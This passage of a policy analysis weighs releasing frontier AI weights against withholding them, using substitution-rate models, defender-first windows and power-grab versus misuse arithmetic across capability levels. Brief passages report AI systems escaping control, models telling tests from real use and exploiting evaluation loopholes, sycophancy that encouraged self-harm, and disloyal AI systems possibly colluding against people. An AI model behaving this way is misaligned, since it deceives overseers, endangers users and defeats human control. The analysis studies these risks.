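| Controlled access | Approved customers, through the developer's service | Monitor, refuse and withdraw |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders now, everyone after a set time | Control access until the release date |
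| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone now, with refusals trained in | Nothing, though the refusals may put off casual misusers |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone now, with few refusals | Nothing |

Withholding weights affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, look for substitutes if they can't get the model, and can remove its safeguards if they get it. Opportunistic adversaries rarely find a substitute, so their numbers depend on how easily the public can get the model. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own systems. They are stronger when they are varied as well as numerous, because each new maintainer may look after software that nobody else examines.

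A group's rate, λ, measures how quickly it finds a substitute. A group with a rate of 2 a year waits six months on average, and one with a rate of 0.5 waits two years. A group's chance of finding a substitute in the coming week doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. Rates for separate routes add up, so a group with a rate of 0.3 a year from theft and 0.65 from a foreign release has a total rate of 0.95. That total is Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 1.05 years on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

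### When does withholding favor adversaries?

To compare access that starts at different times, Commey uses a discount rate, ρ (rho), which makes later years count for less. At the baseline of 0.35, a year from now counts for about 70% as much as today. Permanent access that starts today is then worth 1/ρ, or 2.86 years of access at today's value. If a group has to wait for a time T, its access is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging this over all the possible waits gives the group's discounted access, A:

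A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

For sophisticated adversaries, A is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For defenders, it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Because A always rises with λ, withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Immediate release would raise A to 2.86 for both groups, a gain of 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders.

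A policymaker may care more about the effect of release on a particular date. After t years of withholding, a group still has no substitute with probability e^(−λt), and release helps the group only in that case. Release therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to the group. At the baseline rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year, so release adds more for defenders if both groups can make equal use of the model.

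Other rates reverse this. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. Release can also favor adversaries who find substitutes faster than defenders do, if the model is useful enough to them. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, and the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense, release adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

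Opportunists almost never get access to withheld weights, so release gives them nearly the whole uplift. Withholding works best against this group, but the comparison between sophisticated adversaries and defenders leaves it out. Even if those adversaries have better access than defenders when weights are withheld, that is not enough to show that release is the better policy.

### When does release beat control?

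Commey first considers a simplified case in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries eventually find substitutes, so withholding the weights prevents only a fraction of the harm they could do with the model. That fraction is ρ / (λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which they find substitutes. At the baseline values of ρ = 0.35 and λ = 0.95, it is 27%.

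Let H be the harm per year that sophisticated adversaries do once they have the capability. Let G be the yearly net gain from everything else that release changes, such as stronger defenders, cheaper access and more opportunistic misuse. Release beats control when G is larger than H × ρ / (λ + ρ). Solving for λ gives the threshold rate:

λ* = ρ × (H − G) / G

Release is better if adversaries find substitutes faster than λ*, and control is better if they find them more slowly. There is no such threshold if G is zero or negative, when control is better however fast adversaries are, or if G is at least as large as H, when release is better however slow they are.

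If one unit of capability in defenders' hands prevents one unit of harm, the baseline values give the following yearly effects of choosing safeguarded open weights over controlled access, in arbitrary units.

| Effect | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Defenders protect more | +0.606 |
| Other benefits, such as privacy and competition | +0.260 |
| Opportunists do more harm | −0.211 |
| Nobody can recall the weights | −0.133 |
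| Net gain, G | +0.522 |

Release increases the benefit from defenders partly because they get access sooner and partly because more of them get it. If the weights are withheld, defenders have 1.049 units of protective capability for about two-thirds of the discounted time. Release gives them 1.5 units from the start, minus 13% because the safeguards sometimes block legitimate work.

If a unit of capability does as much harm in attackers' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands, H is 1.10 and the threshold is about 0.39 a year. Sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95, well above the threshold, so release is better. If a unit does twice as much harm as it prevents, H is 2.20 and the threshold rises to about 1.13, above their rate, so control is better. Nobody has measured the ratio of harm done to harm prevented, and it probably differs between software and disease.

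Defenders can also change the threshold. Commey shows that the case for release gets stronger when many independent defenders add more protection, provided release reaches many more of them than control does. When attack is twice as productive, raising the value of this wide participation from 0.55 to 0.75 lowers the threshold to about 0.80, which makes release the better option again.

A state that already has an equivalent model is an extreme case, because withholding the weights prevents none of the harm it can do. Release is then better whenever G is positive. The objection that attackers already have other tools applies to that state, but G still includes the effect on opportunists, which counts against release.

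### How often does a defender-first window work?

A window gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying and τ (tau) the length of the window in years. The chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. With μ at its baseline of 2.5, defenders take about five months on average. With a window of 1.72 years, the best length in Commey's full baseline calculation, they succeed about 72% of the time.

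| Length of window | Baseline: defenders 2.5, adversaries 0.95 | Defenders twice as fast: 5 and 0.95 | Slow defenders, fast adversaries: 0.5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 84% | 11% |
| 1.72 years | 72% | 84% | 11% |

The last column includes Commey's example of a one-year window that is almost useless. Defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, so the window succeeds about 11% of the time, as would one that never closed. Faster deployment by defenders helps more than a longer wait. At the baseline, doubling their speed makes a six-month window more successful than an endless one at their original speed. Commey therefore recommends tying the release date to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

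Real defenders may be slower than the baseline. Maintainers fixed at most 39% of the flaws on Anthropic's May list by early November, a rate of roughly 1.1 a year, not counting the time customers take to install a fix. GLM-5.3 took five months to catch up with Mythos Preview, which would put the adversaries' rate at 2.4 a year. At those rates, no window could succeed more than about 31% of the time. Both rates are rough, since some reported flaws may not need fixing and one release is weak evidence of the average wait. Early access seems to help the companies that get it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that firms given Mythos Preview roughly doubled the hidden flaws they removed, relative to excluded Chinese and Russian firms.

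*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same kind of window as a game with weekly rounds. A laboratory first decides when each side gets a new model. A defender then has to find a flaw and write, test and ship a repair, which users take nine weeks to install. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or study a shipped repair to learn where the flaw was. Every step has a fixed chance of succeeding each week.

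The chances used for Mythos Preview imply that a defender ships a repair after about 10.2 weeks on average, while an attacker with the same model has a working exploit after about 7.1. An attacker who has only Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 11.7 weeks, so a defender who gets Mythos Preview first finishes sooner on average. Having a better model than the attacker protected the defender. When both sides always had the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses.

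With two flaws to race over, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for four successive pairs of models, randomly varying the probabilities 150 times for each pair. Some window was better than immediate release in 80% to 95% of the variations.

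Landolt and colleagues take their chances of success from five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1 with different instructions, which read test results and estimated weekly rates. Five copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the variations allow for. The harm from waiting is also an assumption, and assuming more harm shortens the best window. Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers stay on the older model until the window closes. Commey drops that assumption, which matters because GLM-5.3 arrived just before a 168-day window would have closed.

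### What did the simulation find?

In the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm rises faster than capability, so a large advantage for adversaries does disproportionate harm. In the baseline case, the defender-first window does slightly better than safeguarded open weights. The best window is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation.

A single baseline is limited evidence, so Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges. The inputs include the two groups' rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the speed of deployment and the loss from being unable to recall the weights. The next table gives each policy's baseline score (closer to zero is better) and the share of combinations in which it was the best of the four.

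| Policy | Baseline score | Share, reference ranges | Share, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Opportunistic misuse had the largest effect on controlled access, which ranked first in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Faster substitution by sophisticated adversaries cut its share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Safeguarded open weights did best where wide participation strengthened defenders most. Their share rose from 26.8% in the lowest quarter of that range to 60.4% in the highest.

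With the other inputs at the baseline, the best policy changes as misuse grows. Minimally restricted weights are best when there is hardly any misuse, because safeguards then have little to prevent and only hinder users. Safeguarded weights are best at moderate levels, and the defender-first window is best at higher ones. Control is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

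Safeguards can therefore be worth having even though experts can remove them. In the simplified version, the baseline safeguards prevent 0.384 units of opportunistic misuse a year, but they reduce defenders' protection by 0.195 units and other benefits by 0.06 units. If misuse were less than about half as common, the safeguards would do more harm than good.

These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so a policy that wins 43.6% of the combinations doesn't have a 43.6% chance of being right. Widening the ranges raised controlled access's share of wins from 7.7% to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights. Of the defender-first window's 642 wins, 118 were near ties, with margins below 0.01 units. The typical margin over the runner-up was 0.227.

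Commey also varied how long each group needs to put released weights to use. In that comparison, immediate safeguarded release did better than the defender-first window only when defenders were ready sooner than sophisticated adversaries. Defenders may find it hard to be ready first with the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and a state agency can get that many more easily than a hospital can.

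### Are the baseline rates realistic?

None of the inputs was measured, as Commey says. The missing data include how long each group takes to find a substitute, how many opportunists a release would enable, and how often a closed service blocks legitimate defenders. The formulas still show which of these facts an argument for or against release depends on.

The baseline rates may be too low because of open-weight releases. Many measurements put the best open models four to eight months behind closed ones, and a foreign release reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. Commey leaves out such shared events by treating the two groups' waits as independent. Adding a shared route with a rate of 2 a year to both groups raises discounted access to 2.55 for sophisticated adversaries and 2.53 for defenders, which almost eliminates the adversaries' advantage. But withholding would then prevent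 only about 11% of the harm those adversaries could do, compared with 27% at the baseline.

These figures would hold only while other laboratories keep publishing models close to the frontier and equal test scores mean equally useful tools. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, adversaries and defenders would both lose that source of new models. State agencies could still try to steal models, but small defenders would have few options left, so withholding weights could favor adversaries much more than it does today.

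### Where does the developer's own power come in?

The three groups don't include the laboratory or its government, so nobody in the model can use exclusive access to take power. Commey's one-time cost of controlled access covers this danger, along with a break-in at the developer or a failure that hits all its customers at once. In the baseline that cost is zero, while safeguarded open weights have a cost of 0.38 because nobody can recall them.

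This choice can decide the result. In the simplified version, when a unit of capability does twice as much harm as it prevents, control beats safeguarded release by about 0.20 units. A one-time cost of control just above 0.20 would reverse that ranking, and it would be only about half the cost the baseline assigns to open weights. The simulation did vary the cost of control, from 0 to 0.65, and controlled access came out best in 25.8% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of that range but 12.7% in the highest.

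A single fixed estimate of harm also can't show how the danger changes. Exclusive access to a system might threaten people's liberty if it can replace an army, but not if it only writes good emails. The estimate would have to rise with the system's ability and with how far everyone else is behind. The same is true for loss of control, because an AI system that copies itself could do more damage each month, yet the comparison counts it only as part of the one-time harm of open release, if at all. The comparison therefore needs a separate estimate of the danger of a power grab at each level of capability.

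At a discount rate of 0.35, a harm ten years away counts for about 3% of the same harm today. That rate may suit a software flaw, which people fix or forget, but a regime that nobody can remove would do most of its harm in later years. Commey keeps the rate fixed throughout the simulation and also fixes the order of the policies' other benefits. Minimally restricted weights are always at least as beneficial as safeguarded ones, and controlled access is never more beneficial than either. Commey calls this ordering the most consequential assumption in the model's structure.

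The formulas describe what would be best for society, but laboratories decide whether to release weights. A company that sells access earns money from withholding weights whether or not doing so protects anybody, so it may withhold too much. A company that wants to undercut a competitor may publish too much, because the misuse harms other people.

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the decision whether to publish as a race in which each laboratory cares only about its position relative to its best rival. A laboratory that publishes gains from outsiders' improvements and from its reputation, but its rivals can learn from what it published. It publishes if its own gain is larger than its strongest competitor's.

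In a hypothetical race, three laboratories have 100, 95 and 60 points of progress. Publishing gives any of them 5 points. It also gives each rival 8 points if the publisher is the first or second laboratory, but only 1 if it is the third. Only the third laboratory has a reason to publish, because doing so cuts its gap to the leader from 40 points to 36. If the second publishes, its gap grows from 5 points to 8, and if the leader publishes, its lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.

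This fits the present market, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best weights private while companies behind them publish theirs. Revenue could explain the same pattern, and Mladenovic and colleagues did not test their model against data. They also judge outcomes by total scientific progress, without counting harm from misuse. But if they are right about the incentive, open weights are a fragile hedge against concentrated power. Once the third laboratory's work became as useful to its rivals as the leaders' work, the laboratory would lose by publishing. It would then have reason to stop just when its models had become good enough to limit the leaders' power.

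## At which capability levels does each end state become the likeliest?

Publishing a model's weights gives some attackers a tool they would not otherwise have, but it may also stop somebody from seizing power. Which effect is larger depends on what the model can do and how well people can defend themselves. Commey counts the danger of a power grab only as part of a fixed cost. Davidson and colleagues describe power grabs in detail but don't calculate how many attacks wide access would cause. The comparison below uses invented numbers, so it can only show what the answer depends on.

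### How many attacks must defenses stop?

Release is the better bet when the harm it adds through misuse is smaller than the harm it prevents by making a power grab less likely:

N × a × s × m × D(attack) < g × r × D(grab)

On the left, N is the number of people or groups who hold the model, and a is the number of attacks each attempts per year. The success rate, s, is the chance that an attempt works if nobody stops it, and m is the share of attempts that defenses miss. On the right, g is the yearly chance of a power grab if the weights stay private, and r is the share of that chance that releasing the weights removes. Each D is the damage from one such event.

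Suppose 100,000 people or groups hold the model and each attempts an attack once in 100,000 years on average, so together they make one attempt a year. If 10% of attempts succeed without defenses, there is one successful attack every ten years. Suppose also that a power grab has a 1% chance of happening each year and that release halves that chance. Release then prevents one power grab every 200 years. If the two events are equally bad, release does more good than harm only if defenses stop more than 95% of attempts, leaving fewer than one successful attack every 200 years.

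| Assumption | Successful attacks per year without defenses | Power grabs prevented per year | Share of attacks defenses must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.1 | 0.005 | 95% |
| A power grab is five times as bad as an attack | 0.1 | 0.005, counted five times | 75% |
| Every attempt that nobody stops succeeds | 1 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Half the attackers could get equal help elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.005 | 90% |
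| Rival closed laboratories already halve the chance of a power grab | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 97.5% |
| Open models are too weak to help much, so release removes only a tenth of the chance | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99% |

The damage ratio matters most to people who fear concentrated power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in August 2026 that centralization worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). In the first example, someone who thinks a power grab is 20 times as bad as an attack should favor release even if defenses stop nothing.

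Competition between closed developers weakens the case for releasing weights. Ramez Naam (2026), a technologist and science fiction writer who favors wide access, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that several closed developers are already much less dangerous than one, and that open weights add to this protection. If he is right, release prevents fewer power grabs than it would if a single laboratory led, so defenses against misuse have to be better to justify it.

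The number of holders may be much larger than 100,000. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although one person or program may account for many of them. A million holders, each making attempts at the same rate, would raise the required share to 99.5%. But most people who download a model have no interest in attacking anyone, and the few who do may have been among the first to get it, in which case later downloads add less danger than early ones.

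### What do rogue deployments and permanence change?

An AI system running outside anyone's control can do damage even if nobody who holds the weights wants to attack. Suppose release adds a 0.2% yearly chance of such a disaster, and that the disaster would be as bad as a successful attack. In the first example, this cancels two-fifths of the benefit from preventing power grabs, so defenses must stop 97% of attacks instead of 95%. If release adds a chance of 0.5% or more, it is the worse choice however well defenses work against human attackers.

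The figure should count only the risk that open weights add, because closed models can escape control too, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Wide access might also lower the figure by helping people detect and stop rogue systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless think, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), that one person who sets loose a capable enough agent could cause an irreversible loss of control. They concede that early attempts were harmless, including ChaosGPT, an agent that its maker had instructed to cause harm.

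Developers cannot recall open weights, so the benefits of a release have to outweigh its risks for years. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version, but Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b this way.

If defenses stop 98% of attacks in the first example, release adds a 0.2% chance of a successful attack each year and prevents a 0.5% chance of a power grab, a net gain of 0.3 percentage points a year. Suppose that after three years somebody finds a method that raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, and by then the model is too old to help anyone resist a power grab. From then on, release adds a 1% chance of a successful attack each year and prevents nothing, so one year more than cancels the gain from the first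 three. The developer of a closed model could withdraw it at that point.

A published model protects against a power grab only while it is nearly as capable as the best models, but it can give the same help with a weapon for as long as the weapon works. Better defenses can make an old model harmless. This is likely for attacks on software, because owners eventually update or replace it, and less likely for attacks that use disease.

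A power grab can also be permanent. If an attack does all its damage once and a regime does a tenth as much damage every year, a regime that lasts 50 years is five times as bad as the attack, and the required share falls to 75%. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow. But an engineered pandemic could also permanently end a civilization, so permanence isn't always a reason to release weights.

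### What happens at each level of capability?

The next table shows the likeliest end state at four levels of capability. It assumes that open models stay four to eight months behind closed ones and that the United States and China keep most of the world's AI chips. Nobody has measured how likely these outcomes are, so the entries are judgments based on the comparison above and the evidence on attacks, defenses and power. The entries for the highest level are the least certain.

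| Capability | Defense | With open release | With closed release | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest help with ordinary work | Strong | Balanced power | Balanced power | Nobody can seize a country or kill thousands with such a model |
| Modest help with ordinary work | Weak | Balanced power, with more fraud | Balanced power, with slightly less fraud | Each attack does little damage |
| Strong hacking, but people can repair the flaws | Strong | Balanced power | Balanced power | Owners repair most systems before attackers reach them |
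| Strong hacking, but people can repair the flaws | Weak | Unmanaged multipolarity, perhaps until a government clamps down | Balanced power, while several developers compete | Attackers anywhere can reach systems that stay broken for years |
| Help with weapons that could kill millions | Strong | Balanced power | Balanced power | Controls on materials, early detection and protective equipment stop nearly every attempt |
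| Help with weapons that could kill millions | Weak | Unmanaged multipolarity | Balanced power, unless someone steals the weights | A few attackers among many holders may be enough |
| Replacing most officials, soldiers or researchers | Strong | Balanced power if many parties own chips, otherwise concentrated control | Concentrated control | Whoever commands the AI no longer needs the people it replaces |
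| Replacing most officials, soldiers or researchers | Weak | AI control | Concentrated control, or AI control if the systems disobey | One system that nobody can stop may be enough |

At the modest level, there is little danger from either concentrated power or misuse. A model that drafts emails wouldn't help anyone carry out a coup, so releasing it doesn't help prevent one. The choice then depends on lower prices, privacy and independence from a supplier, which favor release unless the model makes some ordinary crime much easier. Models that generate fake sexual images, for example, can do serious harm without threatening anyone's hold on power.

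GLM-5.3 brought open-weight models to roughly the hacking level in August 2026. Some systems are easier to defend than others. Hendrycks and colleagues think that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, can hold up fairly well. But the software that runs power grids and water plants can go without repairs for years or decades, because operators can't switch it off or because the company that wrote it no longer exists. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an attack that makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that could burn out transformers. Replacing those transformers takes years, so a flaw that programmers can fix in a day could cause damage that lasts much longer.

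Closed release is also risky at this level, because if only one company and its government had the strongest hacking model, they could break into the systems of everyone who hadn't yet patched them. The table lists balanced power as the likeliest end state because several developers sell comparable models and because control of computers doesn't yet give anyone control of an army.

Open and closed release differ most clearly at the biological level. A weapon that kills at random is a poor tool for governing a country, so a developer gains little political power by keeping this ability private. Approved virologists could still use it through the developer's service after identity checks, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A single successful attack could be catastrophic, and in the first example defenses must stop 95% to 99.5% of attempts even if the attack is no worse than a coup.

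Withholding a general model to protect against biological attack also withholds its skill in law, languages and programming, which people could use to resist a would-be ruler. Developers might avoid this trade-off by removing dangerous biology from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which such filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but also a study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss.

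The length of the lag and the ownership of chips affect each level differently.

| Capability | If open models fall further behind | If a few owners hold most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Modest help | Little changes, because an older model does the work | Little changes, because small models run on cheap computers |
| Strong hacking | Defenders with early access get longer to make repairs, while everyone else waits | Large campaigns get harder for small criminals, and wide searches for flaws get harder for small defenders |
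| Weapons that could kill millions | Governments get longer to stockpile masks and improve detection | This gives little protection, because an attacker may need only a modest number of answers |
| Replacing most officials, soldiers or researchers | Open models stop being a check on the leader | Equal weights no longer mean equal power, because one side can run thousands of times as many copies |

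Nathan Lambert, a researcher who develops open models, stresses how much they cost to run. According to 4o4 AI, he estimates that a model with about 8 trillion parameters, his rough guess at the size of Claude Mythos, would need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He offers these figures only as an illustration. At that rate, a week would cost $70,000, too much for a teenager but affordable for a successful ransomware gang. A would-be poisoner with ten questions, however, could rent the chips for just an hour.

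A slowdown at the closed laboratories would also shorten the lag. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* argues that open models may therefore be much more dangerous if the leading companies slow down. Open developers could close the whole gap if they kept going while the closed laboratories stopped for six months. Defenders who rely on closed models would then lose their head start just when a government had decided that AI was too dangerous to develop at full speed.

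### When would developers and advocates stop publishing?

Even strong supporters of open weights have named conditions that would change their minds. Naam would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk." That threshold is near the top of the table, above hacking and probably above help with most weapons. Lambert accepts that hacking models may eventually become too harmful to publish, according to 4o4 AI.

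Meta has moved both away from and back toward open weights. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume publishing some models. Axios reported that Meta was releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer and would release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks.

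In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg warns against restricting what individuals can use, because he thinks restrictions lead to centralization. He expects wide access to hacking ability to make computers safer, and wants laboratories to give the government early versions of new models so it can repair critical systems first. On biological and chemical weapons, he would change course "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge." He points out that people have been able for decades to make harmful compounds but rarely have, perhaps because there is no money in it.

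Waiting for examples is reasonable if the early ones are small, as Alexander expects. But by then the weights that helped the attacker would be on thousands of private computers, so Meta could change its next release but not the one the attacker used. Meta also gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't list the criteria.

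He supports wide access with a thought experiment about lawyers. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. The example works because a trial has two sides, and each lawyer can answer the other's arguments. He says the same of hacking, where a defender's model can find and repair the flaw that an attacker's model would use. The argument is harder to extend to disease, because a victim's superintelligent virologist can't counter a virus that is already spreading the way a lawyer counters an argument.

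OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss-120b on tests of versions it had deliberately made more dangerous. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even these versions stayed below "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. The company also considered that existing open models did nearly as well on most biology tests. It didn't promise to withhold every future model that reaches High, but its choice of tests suggests that its threshold for withholding a model is well below the extinction risk that Naam has in mind.

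Such a line works only if tests detect the ability. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI's comparison with existing models also shares a weakness with every test of marginal risk, because the baseline rises with each release.

In October 2026 Buterin supported Moonshot's decision to leave the strongest offensive hacking skills out of Kimi K3.1, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. He wrote that the world needs as much time as it can get to check old code and prove new code correct before the most powerful attacks arrive. He thinks restricting what a model can do is much less harmful than restricting who may use it. He fears a society where credentials and nationality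 make some people second-, third- or fourth-class citizens in their access to AI.

On December 1, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) described Buterin's objection to "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. He thinks this would centralize decisions about advanced AI and make institutions trust one another less. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he replied to Alexander a few days later, arguing that safety should not depend on one company's decisive lead. So he accepts a delay for the most dangerous hacking skills, but not a permanent monopoly on the strongest models.

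Hendrycks and colleagues propose the most general rule, which is to spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. They want an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. They think publishing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such weapons.

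Most of these thresholds allow publication at the modest level and forbid it somewhere between strong hacking ability and the ability to replace whole professions. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Meta most about biology, where they would act before there is evidence of harm and Meta would wait for it. Wang, one of Hendrycks's coauthors, now works for Meta.

### Why is the highest level the hardest?

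The danger of a power grab is greatest when AI can replace the people who might refuse to take part, but attackers are also most dangerous with AI that capable. Suppose the chance of a power grab rises from 1% to 10% a year, release still halves it, and every attempted attack that defenses miss now succeeds. With the same 100,000 holders, defenses must still stop 95% of attacks, as in the first example, because the harm that release prevents and the harm it causes have both grown tenfold.

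The total danger has also grown tenfold. With private weights, there is a 10% chance of a power grab each year. With public weights and defenses that stop 95% of attacks, the yearly chances are about 5% for a power grab and 5% for a successful attack. Publishing the weights mainly changes which kind of disaster is likely, because the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is about 65% under either policy, compared with about 10% in the first example.

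Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They worry that governments racing to build advanced AI may accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of it, because each is more afraid of falling behind.

Release may also do less to prevent a power grab at this level, because open models' lag of months matters more once AI speeds up AI research. If they fall so far behind that release removes only a tenth of that risk, defenses in the example above would have to stop 99% of attacks.

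Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree over how much a six-month lag matters. Buterin argued in July 2025 that if the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fill buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that a hostile AI six months ahead would probably still win, by finding a strategy the weaker one had missed or by sabotaging its defenses. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects making an AI reliably loyal to take longer than three months, so the careful companies would fall behind.

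Davidson answered that a six-month lag seems fine because physical infrastructure takes years to build. The disagreement is partly about whether a takeover would require factories, armies and laboratories, where delays are long, or could happen through hacking and persuasion, where delays are short. Open models are a much better check in the first case.

The number of AI systems matters less if they share the same faults. Zuckerberg wants many people and companies to have agents with different goals, so that the agents compete and check one another. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski, objected that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data. Finnveden, who co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", added that if several superintelligent systems were all disloyal, they would probably cooperate against people and divide the gains. Another commenter thought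 one of them might instead side with humanity for a larger share. Zuckerberg thinks that making agents trustworthy enough for billions of people to use will solve the loyalty problem, but a system can serve people well in daily life and still behave differently once it has power.

Zuckerberg also describes how a balance of power could collapse. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Its owner would then need only about 1% of the world's computing power to outmatch everyone else combined. He wants the companies that support wide access to build enough computing power to keep up with such a system, while using most of it for people's own goals. Open weights don't provide that computing power, and most countries and citizens can't afford it.

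His plan for stopping criminals and terrorists also depends on unequal computing power, because he expects the police and the army to win by running the same models on many more chips. The same advantage would help a government that wanted to rule without consent. Publishing the weights doesn't determine how many chips each side has, and an equal distribution would make it easier for citizens to resist but harder for the police to stop an attack.

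Some people would rather not reach this level. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called Meta's plan a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause, according to Fortune (2026). Later in 2026, Wang warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that society will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI, but that this "must not" become "an excuse for recklessness".

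Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would last, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. They rely instead on a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each superpower would know that if it tried to monopolize advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training. If that failed, they could attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend.

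If the threat of attack works, states can prevent one another from gaining a monopoly without anyone publishing weights. Each state would need to detect a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from an ordinary one, and a mistake could start a war. Advanced open weights could weaken the threat, because a state could download them and continue its project elsewhere after an attack. The threat would also do little for citizens whose own government used AI to take power at home, unless a foreign rival felt threatened enough to intervene.

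## Can power be spread without publishing the most capable weights?

Developers and governments could spread some of the benefits of powerful AI without publishing the strongest models. They could give defenders a head start, publish models that lack dangerous knowledge, build limits into AI chips, or let outsiders supervise the companies that keep their weights private.

| Option | What it keeps from open weights | Misuse it leaves | End state it mainly guards against |
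|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then everyone | All the benefits, after a delay | Attackers get the model on the release date, or a similar one sooner | Unmanaged multipolarity, if defenders finish in time |
| Vetted users only | Wider use of the best tools, on the developer's terms | Stolen accounts, leaks and rival open releases | Unmanaged multipolarity |
| Open weights without dangerous knowledge | Privacy, ownership and a choice of suppliers | Skills that are hard to separate from useful ones, such as hacking | Unmanaged multipolarity, while still limiting concentrated control |
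| Limits built into AI chips | Local copies, if the chips' overseers allow them | Anything that runs on older or smuggled chips | Unmanaged multipolarity and AI control |
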